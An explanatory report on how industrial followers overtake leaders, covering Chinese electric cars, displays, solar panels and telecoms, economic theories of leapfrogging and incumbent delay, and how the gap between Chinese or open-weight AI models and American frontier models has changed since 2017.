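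Hybrids have been very profitable, and Toyota remains the world's largest carmaker. Toyota could also sell hybrids in China when electric-car subsidies faded in early 2026. Japanese carmakers have long concentrated on hybrids, which made up about a third of sales in Japan in 2025, while electric cars made up less than 3 percent. Toyota may have lost less by waiting than its critics expected. Its battery-electric sales rose 143 percent in the second quarter of 2026, which put it seventh in the world, while Volkswagen was outside the top ten, according to 财闻's *比亚迪重返销冠、特斯拉退居第二！Q2全球新能源车销量年增10.4%* (2026).

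### Why most incumbents responded late

Established carmakers had public evidence of the shift years before most of it happened. BYD launched a plug-in hybrid in 2008, and *Leapfrogging to electric vehicles* (Wang and Kimble, 2011) discussed how China might use the technology to overtake them. Sales were a much weaker sign. In 2020, after more than ten years of subsidies, about 94 percent of Chinese buyers still chose a car without a plug. Most of the change in the market came in the next five years, roughly the time a carmaker needs to develop a new model and build its battery factories.

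Foreign carmakers also made large profits in China while they waited. Rhodium Group calls the country a "cash cow" for most of them until 2022, and nearly all earned higher margins there than elsewhere in the 2010s. Electric cars, meanwhile, lost money. In 2014 Sergio Marchionne, then head of Fiat Chrysler, asked an audience not to buy the electric Fiat 500 because the company lost $14,000 on each one. Economists have a general explanation for why leaders in this position delay, but losses like these were reason enough for a manager judged on yearly profits.

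Some executives doubted that battery cars would ever dominate the market. Akio Toyoda, Toyota's chairman, said in 2024 that they would reach at most 30 percent of it. He may be right, since battery-electric cars were only about 16 percent of world sales in 2025. Others saw the danger but could not change their companies fast enough. Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, warned his managers in January 2020 that the company could end up like Nokia. Volkswagen had spent years promoting diesel engines, until American regulators exposed its cheating on emissions tests in 2015.

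Moving early did not guarantee success either. Nissan launched the battery-electric Leaf in 2010, and for most of the decade it was the best-selling electric car in the world. But Nissan was slow to follow it with other models and sold its battery business to a Chinese company in 2019. The Chinese carmakers BYD and Geely have since been among the bidders for one of Nissan's factories in Mexico.

Foreign carmakers now get technology from the Chinese companies they once taught. The Next Web's *Foreign automakers are not staging a comeback in China* describes how they have turned to Chinese partners for driving software they could not develop quickly enough themselves. Volkswagen bought a stake in the Chinese start-up Xpeng in 2023 to develop cars with it. According to Yicai Global's *BYD, SAIC, Other Chinese Carmakers Post Historic or Annual High Sales* (2026), Germany's Opel agreed in November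 2026 to develop an electric SUV with Leapmotor, a Chinese company founded in 2015, and the two companies expect to build it in Spain.

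## When followers overtake: what the industrial record shows

Followers overtook leaders in telecoms, displays, solar panels and electric cars, but only some of them needed a new architecture to do it.

| Industry | What changed | Who overtook whom | Years taken | Was a new architecture necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms: phones | Touchscreens and new software | Samsung and Apple overtook Nokia | About 5 (2007–2012) | Probably |
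| Telecoms: network equipment | Cheaper and different designs within shared standards | Huawei overtook Ericsson | 12 (2000–2012) | No |
| Displays: first change of leader | Larger sheets of glass | Korea overtook Japan in LCDs | About 8 (1993–2001) | No |
| Displays: second change of leader | Still larger factories, with state money | China overtook Korea in LCDs | Under 20 (from 2003) | No |
| Solar panels | Larger factories and local suppliers | Chinese companies overtook Japanese and German ones | About 10 (2001–2011) | No |
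| Electric cars | Batteries replaced engines | Chinese carmakers overtook foreign ones in China | 23 (2001–2024) | Yes |

The number of years a follower takes to overtake depends on where the count starts. BYD passed Volkswagen 23 years after China's first electric-car program began, but only 16 years after BYD's own first plug-in hybrid. The five years for smartphones look short partly because Samsung had been making phones since the 1990s.

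In displays, solar panels and network equipment, the followers won with essentially the same technology as the leaders. In *A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership*, Mazarr (2026) argues that China has benefited because much of today's competition is in decades-old technologies, such as solar cells and car batteries. A capable second mover can take over such an industry with good engineering, efficient factories and subsidies. Mazarr thinks the United States and its allies, now followers in these industries, can't win them back the same way. Mazarr instead proposes spending tens to hundreds of billions of dollars on experiments with technologies that might replace the current ones. This plan assumes that an architectural shift helps followers more than leaders, and economists have several theories of why it might.

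### Why a leader might refuse a better technology

A new technology often works badly at first, and the leader has more to lose by adopting it. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) modeled this with two countries in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*. In their model, technology improves gradually most of the time and producers get better with practice, so the country that already produces the most pulls further ahead. Occasionally a new method appears, experience with the old one is of little use, and both countries have to start from the beginning.

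Suppose a worker in the leading country makes 100 units a day with the old method and a worker in the following country makes 60. With the new method, a beginner in either country makes 80, and an experienced worker will eventually make 200. By switching now, the follower gains 20 units a day per worker and the leader loses 20.

Wages matter too, because the leading country is richer and pays more. If a day's work costs $90 there and $60 in the following country, the labor in each unit costs:

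| Method | Leading country | Following country |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 90 cents | $1.00 |
| New, at first | $1.13 | 75 cents |
| New, after long practice | 45 cents | 30 cents |

With the old method, the follower couldn't compete despite its low wages. With the new one it undercuts the leader immediately.

Firms in the leading country may not switch to the new method even if they know it will reach 200 units. Brezis and colleagues assume that what one firm learns soon spreads to its neighbors, because engineers meet, talk and change jobs. Each firm would therefore rather keep using the old method while others bear the expense of learning the new one, so nobody switches. That choice makes sense for each firm but can be bad for the country, and a well-informed government might improve the outcome by subsidizing the new method.

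The follower's entry then pushes down the leading country's relative wages. In the example, they fall from 1.5 times the follower's wages to 1.25 times, at which point both countries produce at the same cost. The follower keeps improving and eventually passes 100 units a day. A firm in the old leading country that switches to the new technology then still starts at 80, because only the follower has experience with it.

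Brezis and colleagues illustrate this with the Netherlands, which in the eighteenth century was richer than England and led in shipping, banking and trade. The Dutch showed little interest in cotton spinning, and the English took up the new industry instead.

"Leapfrogging in International Competition" (1993) presents a model in which a lagging country overtakes the leader only under four conditions: the wage gap between them is large, the new method looks unproductive to people who are good at the old one, experience with the old method doesn't help much with the new one, and the new method eventually turns out to be much better. Electric cars in China came fairly close to meeting these conditions. OLED screens did not meet the third, since experience with LCDs was still useful.

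The model's weakest assumption is that learning is shared across a whole country. A large company that keeps its knowledge to itself can treat the early losses as an investment, as Ericsson did when it spent years developing digital exchanges. Knowledge also crosses borders. *Leapfrogging cycles in international competition* (2015) includes this in a later model and shows that two countries can still take turns in the lead if each learns easily enough from the other's inventions.

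### Replacing one's own product or pre-empting a rival

A company that does keep what it learns has to consider its existing profits. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the new product partly replaces one the monopolist already sells. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that the monopolist also has to consider the possibility of a rival introducing the innovation first. Suppose a leader earns $100 million a year from its old product and would earn $120 million as the only seller of a new one. If an outsider launches the new product instead, the outsider earns $60 million and competition cuts the leader's profit to $30 million.

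| What will happen if the leader does nothing | Leader's gain from innovating | Outsider's gain from innovating |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody launches the new product | 120 − 100 = $20 million | $60 million |
| The outsider launches it | 120 − 30 = $90 million | $60 million |

In the first row, the outsider has three times as much to gain as the leader, consistent with Arrow's argument. In the second, the leader has more to gain and should be willing to outspend the outsider. Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on a monopolist earning more ($120 million) than two competitors do together ($90 million).

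Their argument also assumes that everyone knows what research will produce and when. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that a leader may invest less than its rivals when the date of a breakthrough is uncertain. In the example, the leader collects $100 million each year that nobody succeeds, while the outsider earns nothing until it succeeds. A leader may therefore prefer not to hurry even if it knows its profits will end.

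Foreign carmakers in China had both motives, with profits from combustion cars to protect and rivals such as BYD to pre-empt. Economists can't tell from theory which motive is stronger in a given industry, but they have tried to measure both in the computer disk drive industry.

### When familiar parts fit together differently

Both theories assume that the leader understands the new technology and makes a calculated decision about it. In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark describe leaders that tried to make the change and failed because they misunderstood it.

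Henderson and Clark use "architectural" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a change in how a product's parts fit together while the parts themselves stay much the same. One of their examples is a maker of large ceiling fans that faces competition from the first portable fan. Both kinds of fan have blades, a motor and a control system, but these parts interact differently in the portable one.

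The main evidence in Henderson and Clark's "Architectural Innovation" (1990) comes from the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Each new generation looked like a modest improvement, but the leading manufacturer changed almost every time. Engineers at Kasper, one of the early leaders, examined a competing machine from Canon and dismissed it as a copy of their own. They missed changes in how its parts worked together that made it much more accurate.

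Henderson and Clark argue that a company organizes itself around its current product, with a team for each part. The teams learn which questions to ask each other and which to ignore. These habits save time until the connections between the parts change. The company may then miss the resulting problems even if it has all the right specialists.

Clayton Christensen, a business scholar at Harvard, found a similar pattern in disk drives. According to *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), newcomers had an advantage when the drive's layout changed, but not when a component did. In these cases, the amount of new science did not reliably predict how much trouble the leader would have.

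### Windows of opportunity and the three routes

According to Carlota Perez and Luc Soete's *Catching up in Technology* (1988), a follower entering an industry needs equipment, scientific knowledge, practical experience and a suitable location with suppliers and infrastructure. The cost of each changes as the technology ages.

When a technology is new, nobody has much experience, and production is still small enough that a newcomer does not need a huge factory. The scientific knowledge is demanding, but universities often teach much of it openly. As the industry grows, established firms build up experience that outsiders can't easily get. Once the technology is mature, a newcomer can buy much of this experience in the form of machines, but by then a competitive factory is very expensive.

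There are therefore two windows, one at the beginning and one near the end. Perez and Soete thought the early window offered the better chance of really catching up, since a country that enters late may find itself in an industry with little growth left. Chinese makers of LCDs and solar panels did very well by entering through the late one, partly because both markets kept growing for many years. These manufacturers also had the capital for enormous factories, unlike most of the developing countries Perez and Soete were writing about.

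Lee and Lim describe three ways followers catch up after entering an industry. Followers can take the same path as the leaders, as Chinese solar companies mostly did, skip a stage, as Huawei did in telephone exchanges, or take a new path. Lee and Lim's own example of a new path was Korea's adoption of CDMA, and Chinese electric cars are a later example.

Lee and Lim also argued that followers do better when they can predict where a technology is heading and can get knowledge from outside. Display makers had both advantages as they moved to larger glass. A follower choosing a new path has a much harder time predicting the direction, because several technologies are usually competing to replace the current one and most of them will fail.

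### How often do incumbents lose?

The theories explain how a follower can overtake a leader but not how often it happens. The four industries can't show how often either, because they were chosen for this report as cases where followers overtook leaders. Suppose that followers tried to overtake with a new technology a hundred times and succeeded in ten. Someone who studied only those ten would find early bets, patient investors and slow-moving leaders in most of them, and might conclude that this combination usually works, even though the ninety failures could have started in much the same way.

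To avoid this selection bias, a study has to choose its cases without looking at who won. Chandy and Tellis came closer to this than most in *The Incumbent's Curse?* (2000). They began with 49 kinds of consumer durables and office products that sold more than a million units in 1994. From histories and old periodicals, they identified 93 important innovations in these products since 1850. Three experts rated each innovation from 1 to 9 on how different its technology was and how much better it served customers. After four years of work, drawing on more than 250 books and 500 articles, they had reliable information on 64 of the innovations, and 53 of these scored high enough on both scales to count as radical.

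They then looked up which company had first put each innovation on sale, and whether it had been selling the previous kind of product:

| Radical innovations | From incumbents | From newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| All 53 | 47% | 53% |
| Before the Second World War | 27% | 73% |
| After the Second World War | 74% | 26% |

Incumbents rarely produced radical innovations before World War II, but they produced most of them afterward. Chandy and Tellis suggest that this changed because modern technology requires more money and expertise, and because many large companies split themselves into independent divisions that could compete with each other. Their percentages work out to only 23 postwar innovations, 17 of them from incumbents. If five of those 17 had come from newcomers, the split would have been about even.

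An individual incumbent was also far more likely to innovate than an individual outsider, because incumbents were so few. Companies with 2,500 or more employees were never more than 0.25 percent of American manufacturers in the years for which Chandy and Tellis had figures, but large companies launched 42 percent of the radical innovations.

These results are weaker evidence about leaders than they seem, because the study counts any company that sold the older product as an incumbent, whether or not it was ahead. Chandy and Tellis describe how the Japanese company Hattori-Seiko launched the first quartz watch in 1969, after a contest between two of its own divisions. Seiko was an incumbent because it made mechanical watches, but it was also a follower that overtook the Swiss through new technology. One of the dominant Swiss producers adopted quartz so late that it lost much of its position.

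The study also counts who launched first, not who was leading ten years later. A company can be early and still fall behind, as Nissan did in electric cars. But incumbents often have time to respond to a rival's launch. Chandy and Tellis cite earlier research which found that new products launched before the war took an average of 17.7 years before their sales rose quickly, while later ones took 5.8 years.

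Drawing on more recent data, MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation* also reports that established companies tend to produce most of the radical new ideas in any field.

### Testing the theory of disruptive innovation

Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation is the best-known argument that leaders are vulnerable. Incumbents keep improving their products for their best customers until the products are better than most people need. A newcomer then offers something simpler and cheaper to customers the incumbents neglect. Its product improves until it takes over the main market. The incumbents could have made the new product themselves, but they ignored it because it looked unprofitable.

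Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested this account in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), using all 77 examples from two of Christensen's books. They asked one or more experts on each example whether its history matched four elements of the theory. To avoid influencing the answers, they did not mention disruption until the end of the interview.

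| Element of the theory | Cases in which the experts doubted it |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 24 of 77 (31%) |
| The products had become better than customers needed | 60 of 77 (78%) |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 30 of 77 (39%) |
| Incumbents floundered | 29 of 77 (38%) |

Only seven cases, or 9 percent, matched on all four. This casts more doubt on Christensen's explanation than on the idea that incumbents lose, since incumbents floundered in about 62 percent of the cases. But 62 percent is probably much too high as a general rate, because Christensen chose the cases to illustrate his theory, as King (2017) points out in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*. Incumbents also counted as floundering if they lost a substantial share of their market, even if no single follower took the lead.

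In separate 2016 essays, Vázquez Sampere and Bienenstock disputed the conclusions, while Zuckerman asked whether both supporters and critics had been emphasizing the wrong parts of the theory. The experts' answers are also matters of judgment, especially on whether a product was better than customers needed, but a few mistaken answers would not turn seven matches into a majority.

King and Baatartogtokh found other reasons incumbents had struggled. Some had old obligations, such as pensions, that newcomers did not. Kodak, which was not among the 77 cases, was for a time the largest seller of digital cameras in North America, with 28 percent of the market. It still went bankrupt, because digital cameras earned too little without film sales to cover its existing obligations. In at least 40 percent of the 77 cases, changing conditions had made large-scale production more valuable, so only a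 few companies could survive, whether old or new.

In at least 30 percent of cases, newcomers outnumbered incumbents. Suppose three incumbents and 57 newcomers are looking for the best design, and each has the same chance of finding it. There is a 95 percent chance that one of the newcomers will find it, but each newcomer's own chance is less than 2 percent. China's many electric-car start-ups were in this position.

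### Disk drives

Economists have studied this question most closely in the disk drive industry. The main drive size shrank from 14 inches to 8, then 5.25 and 3.5, as computers moved from machine rooms to desks. An industry publication recorded nearly every manufacturer from the 1970s to the 1990s, so researchers can include the companies that failed. Christensen's *Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993) describes how newcomers entered with the new designs, improved them quickly and drove out most of the companies that had founded the industry.

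Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that disk drive companies behind the leader innovated more than the leader did, as Reinganum's theory predicts. The difference was smaller among companies that made drives for their own computers, and when many newcomers were entering the industry. Some of those improvements, however, may only have narrowed the gap without putting a company ahead of the leader.

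King and Tucci (2002), in *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches*, followed 174 organizations from 1976 to 1995 to see which existing manufacturers went on to make the next size of disk drive. Their results seem to favor incumbents. A company with one standard deviation more production and sales experience than average had nearly twice the odds of entering the next market in a given year, whereas Christensen's theory suggests that the companies with the most experience in the old market should have been the slowest to move. Companies already making the size just before the new one had 2.3 times the odds of those that were not, so skipping a size seems to have been difficult.

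The strongest evidence on the leader's motives comes from Igami's *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), which examines why incumbents moved to new hard disk drives later than newcomers did between 1981 and 1998. Igami considered three factors. Incumbents might not want to replace their own product, as Arrow argued, or they might want to pre-empt rivals, as Gilbert and Newbery argued. Their costs of innovating might also differ from newcomers'.

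In a 2011 draft, Igami first uses sales data to estimate how readily buyers would swap a 5.25-inch drive for a 3.5-inch one. The more readily they would, the more a new drive reduces an incumbent's sales of old ones. Next, Igami estimates production costs and calculates the profit each company would make with any given number of competitors. Igami then finds the innovation costs that best explain when each company entered, waited or left. Finally, Igami simulates the industry with one of the three causes removed to see how much the delay changes.

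Incumbents had a strong motive to pre-empt rivals and substantially lower costs of innovating than newcomers, but they still innovated more slowly. According to the published study, their reluctance to replace their own products explains at least 57 percent of the gap. In this industry, then, the reluctance Arrow described was stronger than the motive to pre-empt that Gilbert and Newbery described. The exact percentage depends on the study's model, which assumes, among other things, that companies plan ahead rationally. Managers who misread the market would distort the estimate.

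Igami's result is compatible with King and Tucci's. Experienced manufacturers were the most likely of the existing ones to move, but existing manufacturers as a group moved later than newcomers. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which covers 1977 to 1997, adds that small companies sold their own innovations when they pioneered a new generation of drives, but licensed them when the generation was mature. Leaders of a mature generation tended to keep their lead.

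Disk drives may be a misleading model for other industries. Christensen wrote that no other industry in history had changed so rapidly and unrelentingly. Even for disk drives, his theory did not always predict the outcome. He and a colleague warned makers of 2.5-inch drives that newcomers with 1.8-inch drives would displace them, but the 2.5-inch drive survived and the 1.8-inch drive disappeared.

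### Conditions that favored followers

Comparing successful followers with unsuccessful ones gives a better idea of what mattered than looking at the successes alone. The four industries contain enough failures for a rough comparison.

| Condition | Followers or newcomers that had it | Ones that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| The old technology did not improve fast enough to stay ahead | Chinese makers of electric cars | Solyndra in solar panels; Candescent in field-emission displays |
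| They could buy or hire the necessary knowledge | Samsung in LCDs; Suntech in solar panels | Chinese makers of combustion cars |
| Someone would pay for years of losses | BOE in LCDs | Byton in electric cars |
| They had customers for early versions | Samsung in CDMA phones; CATL in batteries | A123 Systems in batteries |
| Enough other companies adopted the same technology | Nokia in GSM phones | Korean backers of WiBro |

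The first condition is easy to underestimate because people tend to compare a new technology's future with the old one's present. Thin-film solar cells would have beaten the silicon panels of 2008, but silicon panels kept improving. In an example from King and Baatartogtokh, Christensen and a co-author predicted in 2003 that ultrasound would displace X-ray imaging, but X-ray scanners improved, magnetic resonance imaging spread, and ultrasound remained a specialist tool.

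Followers did best when the new technology devalued a skill that had kept them out of the market, as batteries did with engine-making, and when the leader still earned good profits from the old technology. When the new technology used much the same factories and staff as the old, as TOPCon solar cells and OLED screens did, established companies or countries usually stayed ahead, at least for a time.

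Followers still needed money, knowledge and customers when the architecture changed. BYD's success in electric cars relied on its earlier battery business and on government support. The followers that overtook without a new architecture had similar support, and those in displays and solar panels took the lead sooner than BYD did.

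## AI since 2017: who gained from each change of method

Google invented the transformer, but OpenAI used it to take the lead in language models. In 2024 OpenAI released the first model trained to reason at length, and its rivals matched it within months. Chinese developers have since produced many of the designs that make large models cheaper to run, but they have not taken the lead.

| Change of method | Inventor | Who gained most | How long others took to match it |
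|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer language models | Google, 2017 | OpenAI | About 18 months for GPT-3, 11 months for GPT-4 |
| Training models to reason at length | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, then most large developers | 4 to 9 months |
| Cheaper designs for large models | Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others | Developers short of chips | Months, because most of the designs are public |

### The transformer

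Before 2017, the best translation software used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. Each step had to wait for the previous one, so extra chips did little to speed up training. Eight Google researchers removed this bottleneck with the transformer, which replaces recurrence with attention. They tested it on translation and published the design for anyone to use.

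This shift hurt the incumbent much less than the move from engines to batteries did. The transformer suited the chips Google was already building for AI, and Google had more text, computers and researchers than almost anyone. It fell behind because OpenAI took a bigger risk on the same design.

OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, trained a transformer in 2018 to predict the next word in thousands of books. The model had 117 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Larger versions performed better, so OpenAI built one with 1.5 billion parameters in 2019 and GPT-3, with 175 billion, in 2020. Google put more effort into BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words. BERT was better at interpreting text than at writing it, and Google soon used it in its search engine.

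Google was closer to OpenAI in research than in released products. In December 2021 its subsidiary DeepMind described Gopher, which beat GPT-3 on most tests, and another Google team had a working chatbot called LaMDA. But Google had no comparable product when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Its managers worried that false answers would damage a company people relied on for facts. A chatbot also threatened Google's search advertising, so the company had the motive for delay that Arrow described, though nobody outside can say how much it mattered. By 2023 all eight inventors of the transformer had left Google, most of them to found start-ups and one to join OpenAI.

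Google recovered without a new architecture. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and in February 2024 it released Gemini Ultra, which roughly matched the GPT-4 model OpenAI had released eleven months earlier. In March 2025 Google took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, compared with 142.7 for OpenAI's o1. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

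Google could afford this recovery because it had its own AI chips and search profits. It reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors. Before Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, people thought it had dropped out of the race again, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026).

### Models that reason at length

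OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. Earlier models usually started answering immediately, while o1 first wrote out a long chain of reasoning, in which it could try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI trained it to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. o1 did better on mathematics and programming the more time it had to reason.

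Models still used the transformer, but the new training method sped up progress. Epoch AI found that after o1 was released, the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason in this way.

OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users and published little about how it had trained the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek nevertheless released a similar model, R1, on January 20, 2025. It published a description of the training, along with the model's weights (its parameters), so anyone could download and run R1. Developers call such a model open-weight, and they call a model closed if customers can use it only through the developer's service.

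DeepSeek's training method has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and compares each answer with the group's average:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives about 1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training then makes the steps in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. Other common methods need a second large network to estimate how well the model should have done. DeepSeek used the average of the group instead, which saved the compute for that network.

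How quickly DeepSeek caught up depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days, or about 4.3 months, behind at its release. *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also finds a lag of 4.3 months, counting from the day o1-preview passed a given test score to the day R1 did. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) averages several tests and finds R1 still 12.1 points short. By that measure, open-weight models closed the gap only with DeepSeek's May 2025 update, after 8.5 months.

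Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI released o3-mini, which scored 141.0 on Epoch's index against R1's 139.3. In April 2025, OpenAI retook first place from Google with o3. But DeepSeek had come close with much less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates R1's training compute at about a tenth of a speculative figure for o1's. The newsletter suggests that one company's breakthrough also helps others by showing that it can be done, which makes them willing to put more effort into it.

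### Chinese designs for scarce chips

American export controls limit the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Chinese developers therefore had a strong reason to look for designs that need less compute.

**Mixture of experts.** In an ordinary transformer, every piece of text passes through all the parameters. A mixture of experts divides much of the network into many smaller networks called experts, and a simple program called a router sends each piece of text to only a few of them. According to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses about 104 billion at a time, or less than 4 percent. All the parameters still have to be in memory, so even a heavily compressed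 copy takes up about 1.4 terabytes.

Mixture of experts probably helped to narrow the gap. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used many small experts. Cloutier and colleagues scored it at 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier. But DeepSeek was refining a method that the leaders already had. Google researchers developed the modern version in 2017, and OpenAI used it in its own open-weight models in 2025.

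Standard attention compares each new piece of text with every earlier one. DeepSeek's version of **sparse attention**, introduced in September 2025, uses a small component that needs little compute to roughly score the earlier pieces, then runs the full comparison on only the 2,048 most relevant. At the end of a text of 100,000 pieces, this cuts the number of full comparisons by a factor of nearly 50.

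This made long texts much cheaper to process, but it didn't bring China closer to the lead at the time. In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 on Epoch AI's index, about two points behind xAI's Grok 4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0 in November, and DeepSeek's V3.2, which used sparse attention, scored 144.6 in December. The margins of error are several points wide, but the gap had clearly grown, from about two points to about nine.

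**Hybrid linear attention.** A transformer stores notes on every earlier piece of text, which take up a lot of memory when the text is long. Linear attention replaces them with a running summary of fixed size, much like older recurrent networks. A fixed summary loses details, so Moonshot mixes linear attention layers with ordinary ones. *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) reports Moonshot's claim that this cuts the memory needed by up to 75 percent, about what one would expect if three in four layers were linear.

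Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap when it came out in July 2026. It scored within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. In April, the best open-weight models had been six points behind the leader. It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from the new attention layers, because K3 is also larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters compared with one trillion for Moonshot's previous models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It would probably have improved on them even with the old design.

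Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. According to 佘, Moonshot says K3 improved because of original changes to the architecture rather than distillation. 佘 offers K3.1 Pro as further proof, since it appeared after American companies had strengthened their defenses. This is weak evidence because Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further and changing some of its layers, so anything K3 had learned from American models would have carried over.

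None of these three designs made what the leaders already had less valuable. They run on the same kinds of chip, and their developers published them. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention in less than five months. This doesn't settle whether such savings help the follower more than the leader.

### How far behind China was in late 2026

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, is the most thorough comparison of American and Chinese models. CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, concluded that the best Chinese model of the time was about eight months behind. Other estimates run from three months to ten. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives one of the more specialized estimates, based on models' skill at finding and exploiting security flaws.

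| Estimate | What it compares | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026, as of May | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, public tests | 4–6 months |
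| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, private tests | 8–10 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 months |

Comparing open-weight models with closed ones gives nearly the same result as comparing China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. American open-weight models are further behind. Raschka puts the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed models.

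The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was only two months behind. But a model can score well on a public test because its developer prepared for it or because the questions leaked into its training text. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on. On a public set of competition mathematics, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

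To combine its tests, CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty, then:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results. It reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time.

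Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and *How far behind are open models* warns that faulty hosting sometimes makes a model perform worse than it should. OpenAI has also had access to part of one supposedly private mathematics test.

A model's general scores were a poor guide to its cybersecurity capabilities. Anthropic's Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted this estimate with Kimi K3, which came out ten weeks later and rivaled the best American models on important benchmarks. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests Moonshot published and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up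 to the US Frontier?* (2026).

CAISI and its British counterpart then tested K3's cyber skills in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall and the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. This result and Barry's later one fit Amodei's estimate better than K3's general scores did.

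The gap looks smallest in surveys of what users prefer, because most people's questions are too easy to show which model is stronger. The United Nations University notes that in March 2026 the best models of six American and Chinese developers were within 25 points of each other on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by asking people to choose between two answers. On such a scale, a 25-point lead means that people prefer the better model's answer about 54 percent of the time.

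The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured, because it changes abruptly with every release. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, three points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Before it came out, the best open-weight model had been 12 points behind. By early December, after new American releases, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). By Raschka's count, its lag in days grew proportionally much less over roughly the same period, from 64 when Moonshot published the weights on November 4 to 93 on December 3.

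In late 2026, Chinese models appear to have been about three months behind on familiar tests and six to eight months behind on tests their developers could not prepare for. The second estimate is less certain because CAISI's overall comparison predates both K3 and K3.1 Pro. All these figures compare models that customers can use, and as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. None of them measures the catch-up time, which is probably longer.

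Researchers also disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Open-weight models took more than 16 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 to match o1-preview and 4.8 to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so the time roughly halved from each era to the next. *How far behind are open models* finds instead that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

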